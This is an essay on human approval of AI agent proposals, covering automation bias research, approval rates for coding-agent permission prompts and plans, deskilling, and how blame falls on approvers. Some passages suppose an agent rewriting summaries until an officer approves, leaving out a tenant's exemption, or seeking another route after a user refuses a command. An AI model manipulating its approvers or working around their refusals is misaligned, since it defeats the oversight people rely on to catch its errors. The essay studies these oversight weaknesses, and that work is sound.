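The office can calculate the gap only if it knows which proposals were bad, and ordinary records may not show that. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest planting harmless but incorrect proposals, intercepting any that reviewers approve, and counting how many the reviewers catch. In their draft scheme for classifying AI agents by autonomy, a system counts as one in which people approve every important action only if its logs show that the approvals are substantive, with reviewers taking time over proposals, editing some and rejecting others.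 If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the system moves to a more autonomous category, even if its settings require approval.

### Why a rate cannot settle a single click

An approval rate describes how somebody tends to respond, but whether a particular outcome was the approver's act depends on what happened on that occasion. For example, a driver who nearly always checks her mirror may not have checked it this time.

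Ana could have made her 20 bad approvals in two ways. She might have read 80% of her files, caught every bad proposal among them and approved the other 20% unread. Or she might have read every file and caught 80% of the bad proposals, missing the rest because they relied on false records that she could not have detected from the files. Both explanations fit a 20% approval rate for bad proposals, but the 20 bad approvals were rubber stamps only if she left those files unread.

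Ben, likewise, may have read one file closely because he recognised the tenant's name. If so, that approval could be as deliberate as any of Ana's. His poor record makes a close reading less likely but does not rule it out.

Evidence about how the officer handled the particular case helps more than a rate, which averages over many cases. The system may show whether she opened the file, how long she spent on it and whether she asked for a missing document. None of this is conclusive, since an officer can leave a file open without reading it.

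### Six cases

Approval after deliberation is the clearest case. Almost as clear is the case of an approver who had time to read the file but let the proposal through without reading or judging it. The other cases are harder.

Suppose an officer reads the file and thinks an exemption applies, but approves ending the subsidy because the agent is usually right. If she treats the agent's record as evidence that outweighs her own impression, she is responding to reasons. If she would have followed the agent whatever the file contained, she resembles the man with agoraphobia, who sees the reason but does not act on it. Either way, she knows whose subsidy she is ending and could refuse. People often intentionally do things they think they should not, such as having another drink, so ending the subsidy is still her intentional act.

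Buckareff's discussion of manipulation suggests how a misleading summary can differ from the false record that deceived Ana. News that the home team has lost can make someone less charitable, but the decisions that person then makes are still their own. That may not be true if a second party intervenes to bring about a particular decision, knowing that the intervention will produce it. The employer who reported the wrong wages was not trying to end anybody's subsidy. An agent that rewrote each summary until an officer approved it would come much closer to manipulation. A summary that leaves out an exemption lies between the two. An officer who approves it intentionally ends the subsidy, but she does not intentionally end the subsidy of an exempt tenant.

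An officer gives a standing approval when she tells the agent to go ahead in every case of a certain class, such as whenever income is more than double the limit. If she has thought about the class and can withdraw the permission, she intentionally adopts the rule, and each ending is hers as an application of that rule. But she has not judged any individual case. The wider the class, the less she has judged, and permission to do "whatever the agent proposes" would put her in nearly the same position as Ben.

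The table gives a verdict on each condition. The last column concerns whose act the outcome is, and blame may fall differently.

| Case | Control | Knowledge | Alternatives | Whose act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberated approval | Yes | Yes | Yes | The approver's intentional act, even if mistaken |
| File unread but readable | No | Only of the type of action | Yes | The approver intentionally let the proposal through, but did not intentionally end this subsidy |
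| Deferring against one's own judgement | Yes, if the system's record counts as evidence; no, if the approver would defer regardless | Yes | Yes | The approver's intentional act, relying on the system's judgement |
| Impossible quota | No | Only of the type of action | Refusal is possible, but not on the merits | The approver passes on a plan that belongs more to the system or the organisation |
| Misleading summary | Partly, because the approver responds only to the reasons supplied | Not of what the summary leaves out | Yes, but with no visible reason to refuse | The approver's intentional act as the summary describes it, but not under the description it conceals |
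| Standing approval for a class | Over the rule, not over each case | Of the class, not of each case | Yes, while the approver can withdraw it | Adopting the rule is the approver's intentional act, and each result is the approver's only as an application of the rule |

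## How people approve in practice

For more than thirty years, researchers have studied how people respond to bad advice from automated systems, first among pilots, then doctors, and recently software developers who supervise AI agents. Their results give some idea of how often real approvers behave like Ana and how often like Ben, although most studies measure whether people decided correctly, not how they decided.

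### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into weak and strong types. The bias is weak when people follow an automated cue without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong when they have attended to that evidence and follow the cue anyway. The officer in the earlier example shows strong bias by siding with the agent after reading a payslip that shows the tenant's true wages. The bias would be weak if Ben approved the same proposal without opening the file.

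Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence stored in the system as accessible only if someone with the expertise the role calls for could recognise, without unreasonable effort, that it contradicts the cue. If an officer's workload makes checking impossible, her mistake is not automation bias under their definition. Ben had 48 seconds for each item, so his approvals might fall outside the definition even if the payslip had been in the file, though they would still be rubber stamps.

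The two main explanations of why people follow bad cues are that they use the cue as a shortcut to save the effort of looking for information, and that they trust the system more than its reliability warrants. Overtrust can explain both weak bias and why somebody who has already read the payslip would set it aside. Saving effort explains weak bias well, but it does not easily explain setting the payslip aside.

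Each explanation may be right in different conditions. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss research by the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues, who found that believing computers were superior strongly predicted whether people followed bad advice when the contrary information was in plain view. When that information was harder to obtain, Skitka's group thought attention and effort mattered far more. If the housing office's officers are saving effort, it could put the payslip on the approval screen, but officers who overtrust the agent might see the payslip and approve anyway.

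### Early experiments with wrong advice

*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) studied how pilots used checklists during a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the other engine, although the cockpit instruments contradicted it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots using it complied. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automated advice accounts for a difference of 50 percentage points.

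Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 final-year medical students on a simulated prescribing system that gave alerts about unsafe drugs. The researchers warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and asked them to check a drug reference, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% compared with no alerts, but incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%, partly because the students looked up less of the information that could have shown an alert to be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore use the experiment to illustrate weak automation bias.

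The students made errors of commission when they withheld a safe drug because of a false alert, and errors of omission when they missed a dangerous prescription because no alert appeared. One approval can involve both. An officer who ends a subsidy on the agent's recommendation risks an error of commission, and if she assumes that no exemption applies because the summary mentions none, she also risks an error of omission.

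Expertise offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the results show how people respond to what they take to be an AI system's advice, not how often a working product would mislead them.

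### Experts who gave up a correct judgement

Someone who follows bad advice may never have had a view of her own, so to find strong automation bias, researchers need to know what she thought before she saw the advice.

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second limit. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common type of DNA test.

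In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts moved to the AI system's side of the threshold after their unaided estimates had fallen on the other side. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct answer in 38. These 38 are about 7% of all assisted estimates, but in many of the 560 this error was impossible because the AI system was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate must therefore be higher than 7% among experts who had been right and then saw wrong advice.

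Even so, the experts mostly stuck to their own side of the threshold, whether the AI system was right or wrong. On average, their estimates were also closer to the truth with its help. There were 19 harmful changes with the ten-second limit and 19 without it, but the estimates in these cases were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the limit, compared with 19.4 without it.

People can also move part of the way towards advice. A common measure of this is the "weight of advice":

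(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert's first estimate is 20%, the AI system's is 40% and the expert's final estimate is 30%, the weight is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the same experiment, used a related statistical model and found that the AI system's estimate counted nearly as much as the expert's own. It counted more under time pressure, and experienced participants relied on it less.

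Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, a tendency to give too much weight to information one has been shown. But they also note that giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of about one half is generally rational. The average weight alone therefore does not show that the experts were biased. Unlike these experts, an approver whose prompt offers only "approve" and "refuse" cannot choose an answer between her own and the system's.

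Jovchevski and colleagues treat the 38 harmful changes as strong automation bias because the experts had already judged those images correctly. But the experts had made those judgments two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. Estimates of this kind are also unreliable, and some experts might have changed their answers without any advice. We can't tell how many, because nobody in the experiment judged the images twice unaided.

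Another experiment avoids this problem by collecting people's own judgements just before they see the advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants were led to expect an AI system with 96% accuracy, but its accuracy was 90% on the first ten recordings, 60% on the next ten, 50% on the ten after that and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and its picture on the screen also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

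Half of the participants saw the advice before hearing the recording. The others listened, gave their own answer, saw the advice and could then change their answer. The group that judged first had no advantage overall, although the researchers had expected it to resist bad advice better. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who had judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who had seen the advice first.

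There were only two possible answers, and the AI system was always wrong in the last block, so every wrong final answer agreed with its recommendation. The participants who had judged first gave such answers 48% of the time. Their first answers were no less accurate than before and more accurate than the answers they gave after seeing the advice, so some of them must have given up a right answer. This is much better evidence of strong automation bias than the pathology results, though few real systems would fail so completely.

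Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the AI system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants questioned their own judgement when they should have questioned the system.

Doctors may not realise how much they rely on such advice. In interviews reported in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, most of the German trainee general practitioners said clinical decisions remained theirs. One said of an AI system's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three admitted they had once been at risk of being strongly influenced. These trainees were talking about chatbots, not heart sounds, but the experiments are a reason to treat such assurances with caution.

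### When it makes sense to follow the system

It can be rational to defer to a more reliable system. Suppose that, working alone, Ana would decide correctly in 80% of cases and the housing agent in 95%. Suppose also that there are only two possible decisions and that her mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. In 100 cases, we would expect only the agent to be right in 19 and only Ana to be right in 4. If she always sided with the agent when they disagreed, she would be right in 19 out of 23 disagreements, or 83%.

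The policy that led Ana to give up four correct judgements would also have corrected 19 of her mistakes. A researcher who counted only the four might conclude that she was biased. In the pathology experiment, harmful changes outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29, so the policy would look worse there, at least by the 25% threshold.

If the agent's accuracy fell to 60%, the agent would be right in 12 disagreements and Ana in 32, so siding with the agent would be right only 27% of the time. Her policy would go from sensible to harmful without any change in how she worked, and she would have to notice the agent's decline to know that she should stop. In the heart-sound experiment, participants would have done better in the first block by accepting every recommendation and better in the last by ignoring them all, but few noticed the change.

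Some critics doubt that strong automation bias exists. They say that people who follow a system against their own judgement may lack confidence in that judgement, in which case deferring is reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's reliability warrants, however confident the person is. They imagine a loan officer who thinks that an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but isn't sure. An AI system rates the applicant as high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few such applicants, but he follows the rating because the system has usually been right. Its usual accuracy is a poor reason to trust it about applicants it is known to handle badly.

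The example shows that deference can be a mistake even when a person is unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that we can find out whether trust was excessive by checking whether the resulting decisions were correct. This is harder to accept. A system that is right 95% of the time will sometimes mislead people who trust it exactly as much as they should, so a single bad result is not evidence of overtrust, though a run of them is.

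They also cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players saw how a partner had behaved earlier and then decided whether to cooperate. Among players who thought the partner was very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI system encouraged it. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Since these players had formed a firm view of the partner, lack of confidence is a less convincing explanation for why they followed the AI-labelled advice.

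People can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described over-reliance or related biases, but others reported clinicians who dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing an error, even when the system was performing as well as expected. An officer who refused every proposal after one embarrassing mistake would be no more responsive to the proposals' merits than Ben is.

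### Permission prompts for AI agents

In most of these experiments, people used an AI system's advice to make their own decisions. AI agents instead ask their users to approve actions, often many times an hour. Some of the most direct evidence on how users respond comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent that writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. Anthropic's article *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Anthropic published the figure to defend replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly.

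A high approval rate means little on its own, as the totals for Ana and Ben showed, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced one prompt's text with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

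The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have assumed that nothing could go badly wrong. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful. With those caveats, people refused about 3% of ordinary prompts and 13.6% of dangerous ones, a gap of roughly 11 points, compared with 77 points for Ana and 3 for Ben in the worked example with 1,000 proposals.

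The testers also refused less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which users who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to them. However, people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Unless the researchers randomized when each tester would see the dangerous command, part of the decline could reflect which testers saw it late.

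These results suggest that rubber-stamping is common, but an overall rate cannot show whether a particular approval was a rubber stamp. Some of the 910 testers who approved the command may have read it and misunderstood it.

The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. It stopped 800 that testers had approved and missed six that testers had refused. Another 110 got past both. The check was clearly the better filter in this test. But when such a check replaces the prompts, nobody approves individual commands any more. The user has given something closer to a standing approval for whatever the check lets through.

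Many users already give broad permissions. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent not to ask again before running certain commands. The 97% figure excludes the actions that these users never had to approve.

Many reports of damage also involve automatic approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, an agent may ask permission to run a short, familiar-looking command without showing the contents of the script it starts. All of these reports concern failures, so they don't show how often approval works.

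People also approve for reasons unrelated to their opinion of the proposal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. It adds that refusing may seem pointless, because an agent usually looks for another way to do the same thing. In other workplaces, following the system protects the user. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools could predict behaviour but preferred to use them because this made their decisions less risky for themselves. This isn't automation bias, because they did not overtrust the tools.

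Software developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer can therefore review the finished code carefully, as Ana does, and still approve the agent's commands without close review, as Ben does.

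Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers review actions more closely. Among developers who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowledge probably does not make people careless. People who use agents more may hear about more incidents and also approve more actions, although the difference remained when Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. All of these figures are self-reported.

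### Why people may think harder about plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to approve before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, about 13 times the rate for permission prompts. The same people may therefore consider plans carefully but approve permission prompts with little thought.

Anthropic did not test the reasons for this, but several are plausible. A plan shows what the agent means to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. A single command is harder to judge because its purpose depends on earlier steps. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to AI systems as their output becomes harder to check. Rejecting a plan can also lead to a better one, whereas refusing a command mainly delays work the user wants done. Plans probably also come up less often than prompts, which can number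 in the dozens or hundreds each day.

The survey by Wu and colleagues gives some support to the idea that users care most about the direction of the work. 65% of developers said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading the wrong way, and 54% because it has chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who examined the exact code changes were less likely to approve destructive commands without close review, perhaps because seeing the changes gave them something definite to check.

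But plans may be wrong more often than commands, and a user might reject a sound plan because she has thought of something to add. Even if 39% of plans deserved rejection, users who picked which ones to reject at random would not be deliberating. To find out whether users are judging the plans, researchers would have to plant bad plans among good ones, as Anthropic's researchers planted a dangerous command among ordinary prompts.

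If users do think about plans, the figures for prompts understate how much thought goes into their approvals. Suppose Ana agrees with the housing agent on how to handle 20 similar cases and then approves each step at a glance. Unlike Ben, she has already considered what the steps are for, so the steps that follow the plan, but only those, put her decision into effect. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. Users who rely on a plan this way are least likely to check the prompt when the agent departs from it, though the prompt may be their last chance to stop the agent.

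Some experienced users seem to have partly moved from approving each action to supervising the agent and interrupting it. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of Claude Code sessions, which show that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than less experienced users but also interrupt the agent more often.

### Losing the skill to judge

Relying on a system may also make people worse at judging its proposals. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more, and so are less prepared when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to people who oversee AI agents, because they have fewer occasions to look for evidence or consider alternatives. An officer who has read little but two-line summaries for two years might no longer recognise an odd payslip.

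There is less evidence for loss of skill than for automation bias. A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws on studies of other kinds of automation and on early research and personal accounts from people who use AI. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* treats the loss of clinical skill as a long-term risk, since doctors who rely on AI may gradually get less practice. An experiment with 40 recordings cannot test a long-term risk. In the heart-sound study, unaided accuracy did not decline but confidence did, so people may lose confidence in a skill before they lose the skill.

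Loss of skill would be hard to detect from an office's records. An officer who could no longer judge a file might still open it, spend several minutes on it and refuse a few obviously bad proposals. She would respond to fewer of the reasons in the file and decide more cases on the agent's summary, even though she was not rubber-stamping. Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could reinforce itself, since developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback. If that feedback included careless approvals, training could make the agent more likely to produce bad proposals.

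Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate their reviewers and take steps to preserve their skills. The housing office could have each officer decide some cases from the file before seeing what the agent proposes. Schlicker and colleagues found that judging first did not help people catch the AI system's errors, but they think it may still help people keep their ability to judge.

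## Who is to blame when the approval was a rubber stamp

Suppose Ben convinces the tenant that ending her subsidy was not his act, because he did not know whose subsidy it was, the agent supplied the plan and the office set the pace. She can still blame him. The philosopher Olle Blomberg points out in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action* that "I didn't do it" is often a good excuse, but not always. He imagines a bodyguard who falls asleep at his post while somebody kills the man he was guarding. The death may be the bodyguard's fault even though he didn't kill the man.

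We can blame Ben in a similar way without first showing that he ended the subsidy. He may have been negligent not to look at the file. We may be able to trace his fault to an earlier choice, such as taking the job or falling into the habit of approving everything. Or he may be responsible for what another agent did.

### Negligence

Negligence means taking less care than the situation reasonably demands, and it does not require a wish to cause harm. Jovchevski and colleagues regard weak automation bias as negligence when the stakes are high. People who fail to check ought to have known better, because evidence against the system's advice was available to them and their role required them to look for it.

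Nothing in the tenant's file contradicted the proposal, but Ben did not know that. If the file had held a payslip showing her true wages, he would still have approved the proposal, so he was equally careless either way.

Philosophers disagree about whether Ben would also be equally to blame in both versions. With the payslip in the file, opening the file would have saved her subsidy. Without it, Ben is like a speeding driver who hits a cyclist he would also have hit at the legal speed. Those who think luck makes no difference to blame will judge him the same either way. Blomberg assumes, without arguing for it, that luck in how things turn out does affect blame. If Blomberg is right, Ben is to blame for the loss only in the version with the payslip, and in the original case, without it, he is to blame for not looking.

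Ben would have a good excuse if he had no access to the file, or if the office had told him that a colleague had already checked it. But his most likely excuse is that he had no time.

### When there was no time to look

If checking a file properly takes six minutes, Ben could check 40 of his 300 files in a four-hour afternoon. He could have opened the tenant's file, but if he had picked 40 at random, there was only about a 13% chance that hers would be among them. So even if the payslip was there to find, his failure to check any files deprived her of about a 13% chance of keeping her subsidy. An officer who opens none of ten files has done something considerably worse, because he could have checked them all in the same afternoon.

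The workload excuses Ben for leaving most of the files unopened, but perhaps not for approving the proposals. He could have left 260 of them unanswered, or told his manager that nobody could review so many. An officer who wrongly withholds approval causes the office to overpay a tenant for a few weeks, while one who wrongly gives it may leave a tenant unable to pay her rent. An approver who cannot check should therefore lean towards withholding approval.

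Ben might answer that he would have lost his job and that his replacement would have approved everything anyway. This excuse is reasonable for small harms but gets weaker as the harm gets worse. Fear of a reprimand might excuse him for approving a late fee without checking it, but it would hardly excuse him for knowingly risking somebody's home.

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a case with much higher stakes, the Israel Defense Forces' reported use of an AI system called Lavender to produce lists of potential targets during the Gaza war. Human analysts reportedly approved many of these targets with minimal scrutiny, sometimes after only a few seconds. Some observers have called this automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that if the analysts lacked the time to verify the targets, or to act on what they found, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of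 the system, not bias.

The choice of term affects where we look for the fault. If the analysts were biased, something went wrong in their thinking. If somebody misused the system, we should look first at whoever decided how quickly the analysts had to work. But this does not clear the analysts, because an analyst who knows he cannot check a target, and that his approval may get somebody killed, has a very strong reason to withhold it.

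### When the approver looked and deferred

Negligence is a poor description of people who did check what they were approving. In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, investigators found that the operators had followed the system's classification despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong. This is strong automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues object to it on grounds of the operator's autonomy and duty to judge.

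They illustrate the point about autonomy with a radiologist whose software classifies a lung nodule as benign. He sees that the nodule has irregular, spiky edges and that the patient has smoked heavily. He knows both are warning signs and judges the nodule is probably not benign. But he discharges the patient because he thinks the software is a better authority than he is. On theories that require autonomous people to act consistently with their own beliefs, he has failed to govern himself.

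This argument does not cover a radiologist who is unsure and sincerely trusts the software more than himself. For such cases, Jovchevski and colleagues argue that autonomy also requires the ability to revise one's beliefs. One mistaken deferral proves little, but if someone repeatedly gives up correct judgements for wrong advice and never learns to trust the system less, we have reason to doubt that he is using this ability.

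Jovchevski and colleagues' other objection is that we keep people in the loop to weigh the reasons in each case and be able to justify the decision. An approver who defers can say only that the evidence pointed the other way but the system is usually right. They think this justification is not enough when someone's fundamental interests are at stake. They find an error approved in this way more troubling than the same error by a system openly given the authority to decide. That seems right in one respect, since the approver's presence suggests that somebody exercised judgement when nobody did.

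The argument from duty counts against Ben too, because he has even less to tell the tenant. The argument from autonomy is harder to use as a reason for blame. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that overtrust comes partly from workplaces that demand lengthy justifications from anyone who disagrees with the system. Staff may gradually stop believing they have the authority to decide. If an officer defers for this reason, her employer has damaged her autonomy, which is a reason to blame her less.

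Holding approvers accountable may also reduce their errors, whether or not they deserve blame. Jovchevski and colleagues cite work by Skitka's group, which found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. This supports telling Ben in advance that the office will review the quality of his decisions, but it does not show that he deserves blame if the office only ever measured his speed.

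### Tracing the fault to an earlier choice

By item 212, Ben may have been too tired or bored to pay attention. We could still blame him by tracing his fault to an earlier choice, as we do with a drunk driver, but only if that choice was itself a fault and he could have foreseen roughly where it might lead.

Ben's decision to take the job probably fails both tests. There is nothing wrong with becoming a housing officer, and if officers handled ten cases a day when he joined, he had no reason to expect 300. His habit of approving everything is more likely to pass them. Suppose he decided one morning to stop opening files because the agent was nearly always right. He could have foreseen that it would sometimes make a mistake and that he would miss it.

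But many habits do not start with a decision. Ben may have opened fewer files each week until he was opening none. We could blame him for not noticing, but then we are accusing him of negligence again, only over a longer period.

Even if tracing succeeds, the blame may be limited. The philosopher Alfred Mele calls responsibility that comes from an earlier action "second-class". Blomberg argues that if the drunk driver is less to blame than a murderer, this is because he was reckless or negligent, not because his fault came earlier. If he had got drunk in order to run people over, he would be fully to blame for their deaths. Similarly, an officer who stopped reading files so that tenants would lose their subsidies would be fully to blame for each loss. Ben may be less to blame because he only wanted to get through his queue.

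If the quota forced the habit on Ben, the fault lies further back, with the manager who set the quota. She had time to think, could have chosen a lower number, and could easily have worked out how little time the quota left for each proposal.

### Responsibility for what another agent does

If ending the subsidy was the housing agent's act, Ben might still be responsible for it. Blomberg defends this kind of responsibility with two examples. In one, Stringer wants Mouzone dead and shoots at him, with an 80% chance of killing him. In the other, Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered Omar's beloved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will take revenge. Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

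Stringer shoots and kills Mouzone in the first example, and Omar kills him in the second. In both, Stringer acts because he intends and expects his action to lead to Mouzone's death, and it does so in roughly the way he expects. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both examples, whether or not he ordered, threatened or deceived Omar. Omar is also fully to blame in the second, because blame is not a fixed quantity that the two men must divide between them.

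Blomberg's conclusion conflicts with the idea that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone else breaks the chain of causation. One objection to his conclusion is that Stringer's influence over Omar was too fragile, since Omar might have gone home if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg replies that other people's choices are often quite predictable, especially when they have made an agreement or are under somebody's authority. He also thinks people can be responsible for results they bring about in very unreliable ways, such as a murder committed with an absurdly complicated machine. The housing agent is more predictable than Omar anyway, since it stops the payment whenever an officer approves.

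Ben's case lacks the intention, because he did not press the button in order to deprive the tenant of her subsidy. Blomberg argues mainly about people who intend another's act, but he finds it plausible that someone can also be responsible for that act through negligence, though less than fully to blame. He discusses an example by the philosopher Holly Smith, in which a doctor negligently fails to tell a colleague that a treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague uses the treatment and it harms an infant. Blomberg holds that the doctor is to blame for the colleague's use of the treatment as well as for the harm.

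Ben is in a similar position if the file contained a payslip that he should have found. Blame can pass through the housing agent to Ben whether it is a tool, like Stringer's gun, or an agent, like Omar. So we may be able to settle how far Ben is to blame without settling whose act it was.

Ben does not have to answer for everything the agent does. If Omar had killed Mouzone in an especially brutal way that Stringer had no reason to expect, Blomberg would not blame Stringer for the brutality. In the same way, Ben would not be to blame if the agent unexpectedly sent the tenant's records to her landlord.

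The argument applies to the manager too. If she set the quota at 300 because she wanted officers to stop reading files and refusing proposals, she may be fully to blame for Ben's rubber stamps. If she did not think about that effect, she is less to blame. An impossible workload therefore tends to reduce Ben's blame and increase hers, but blame is not a fixed quantity, so an increase in hers does not by itself reduce his.

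### Whether there is a responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that AI systems will cause harms for which nobody is to blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If someone burns down his house while using a candle normally, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

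Machines that keep learning after they leave the factory do not fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses an important meeting, and his company loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the system had since changed its own settings. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

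In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer, Matthias considers closing the responsibility gap by having an expert verify each diagnosis and assume responsibility for it. He calls this solution trivial and rejects it because the software is meant for places that have no expert. He adds that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine.

This goes too far, because checking an answer is often quicker than working it out. An officer who takes half an hour to review a case from scratch might need only six minutes to check the agent's proposal. But Matthias has identified a real temptation for an office to supply the expert without the time to check, since careful checking uses up some of the time that automation saves. The expert then takes responsibility for decisions that nobody has verified.

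Ben's case does not seem to contain a responsibility gap, since he, his manager and perhaps the employer who reported the wrong wages are all at fault to some degree. Ana's case is more likely to contain one. If the employer's mistake was an innocent slip that nobody could reasonably have caught, no one is to blame for the tenant losing her subsidy. But the same thing could have happened in an office with paper files. Matthias himself accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, and that society then bears the loss.

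The philosopher Peter Königs uses this kind of doubt to challenge those who fear responsibility gaps to explain exactly when the gaps arise and why they would be a problem. Another philosopher, Daniel Tigard, denies that technology creates such a gap. He thinks of moral responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies.

Tigard's view is convincing if the tenant wants an explanation, an apology and her money back, because the office can provide all three even if nobody acted badly. It is less convincing if she wants somebody to blame. A serious loss can result from a series of small faults. The people who made them can be blamed, but each fault may seem too slight for what happened to her.

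### The approver as a crumple zone

Blame can also fall too heavily on whoever is closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how people may wrongly blame a human who had limited control over a system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a description of Elish's work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

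Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) observes, for example, that airline pilots remain legally responsible for a modern aircraft even though software controls it for most of its flight.

An approver can be a more convenient crumple zone than a pilot, because every approval leaves a record with a name on it. When something goes wrong, the office can produce a log showing that Ben approved item 212, but not that he had 48 seconds to do it. An organisation that fears a responsibility gap has a reason to appoint an approver to fill it, whether or not the approver can do anything useful.

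Whether Ben is a crumple zone depends on how his blame compares with his control. If he had ten files a day and opened none of them, the office can fairly blame him for the mistakes he let through. If he had 300 files in an afternoon, it would be unfair to treat him as the main culprit, but he isn't necessarily innocent, since he could have spoken up or checked some of the files. An operator can be a crumple zone, blamed more than his control warrants, and still deserve a little blame.

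### Whether a signature can bear the moral weight

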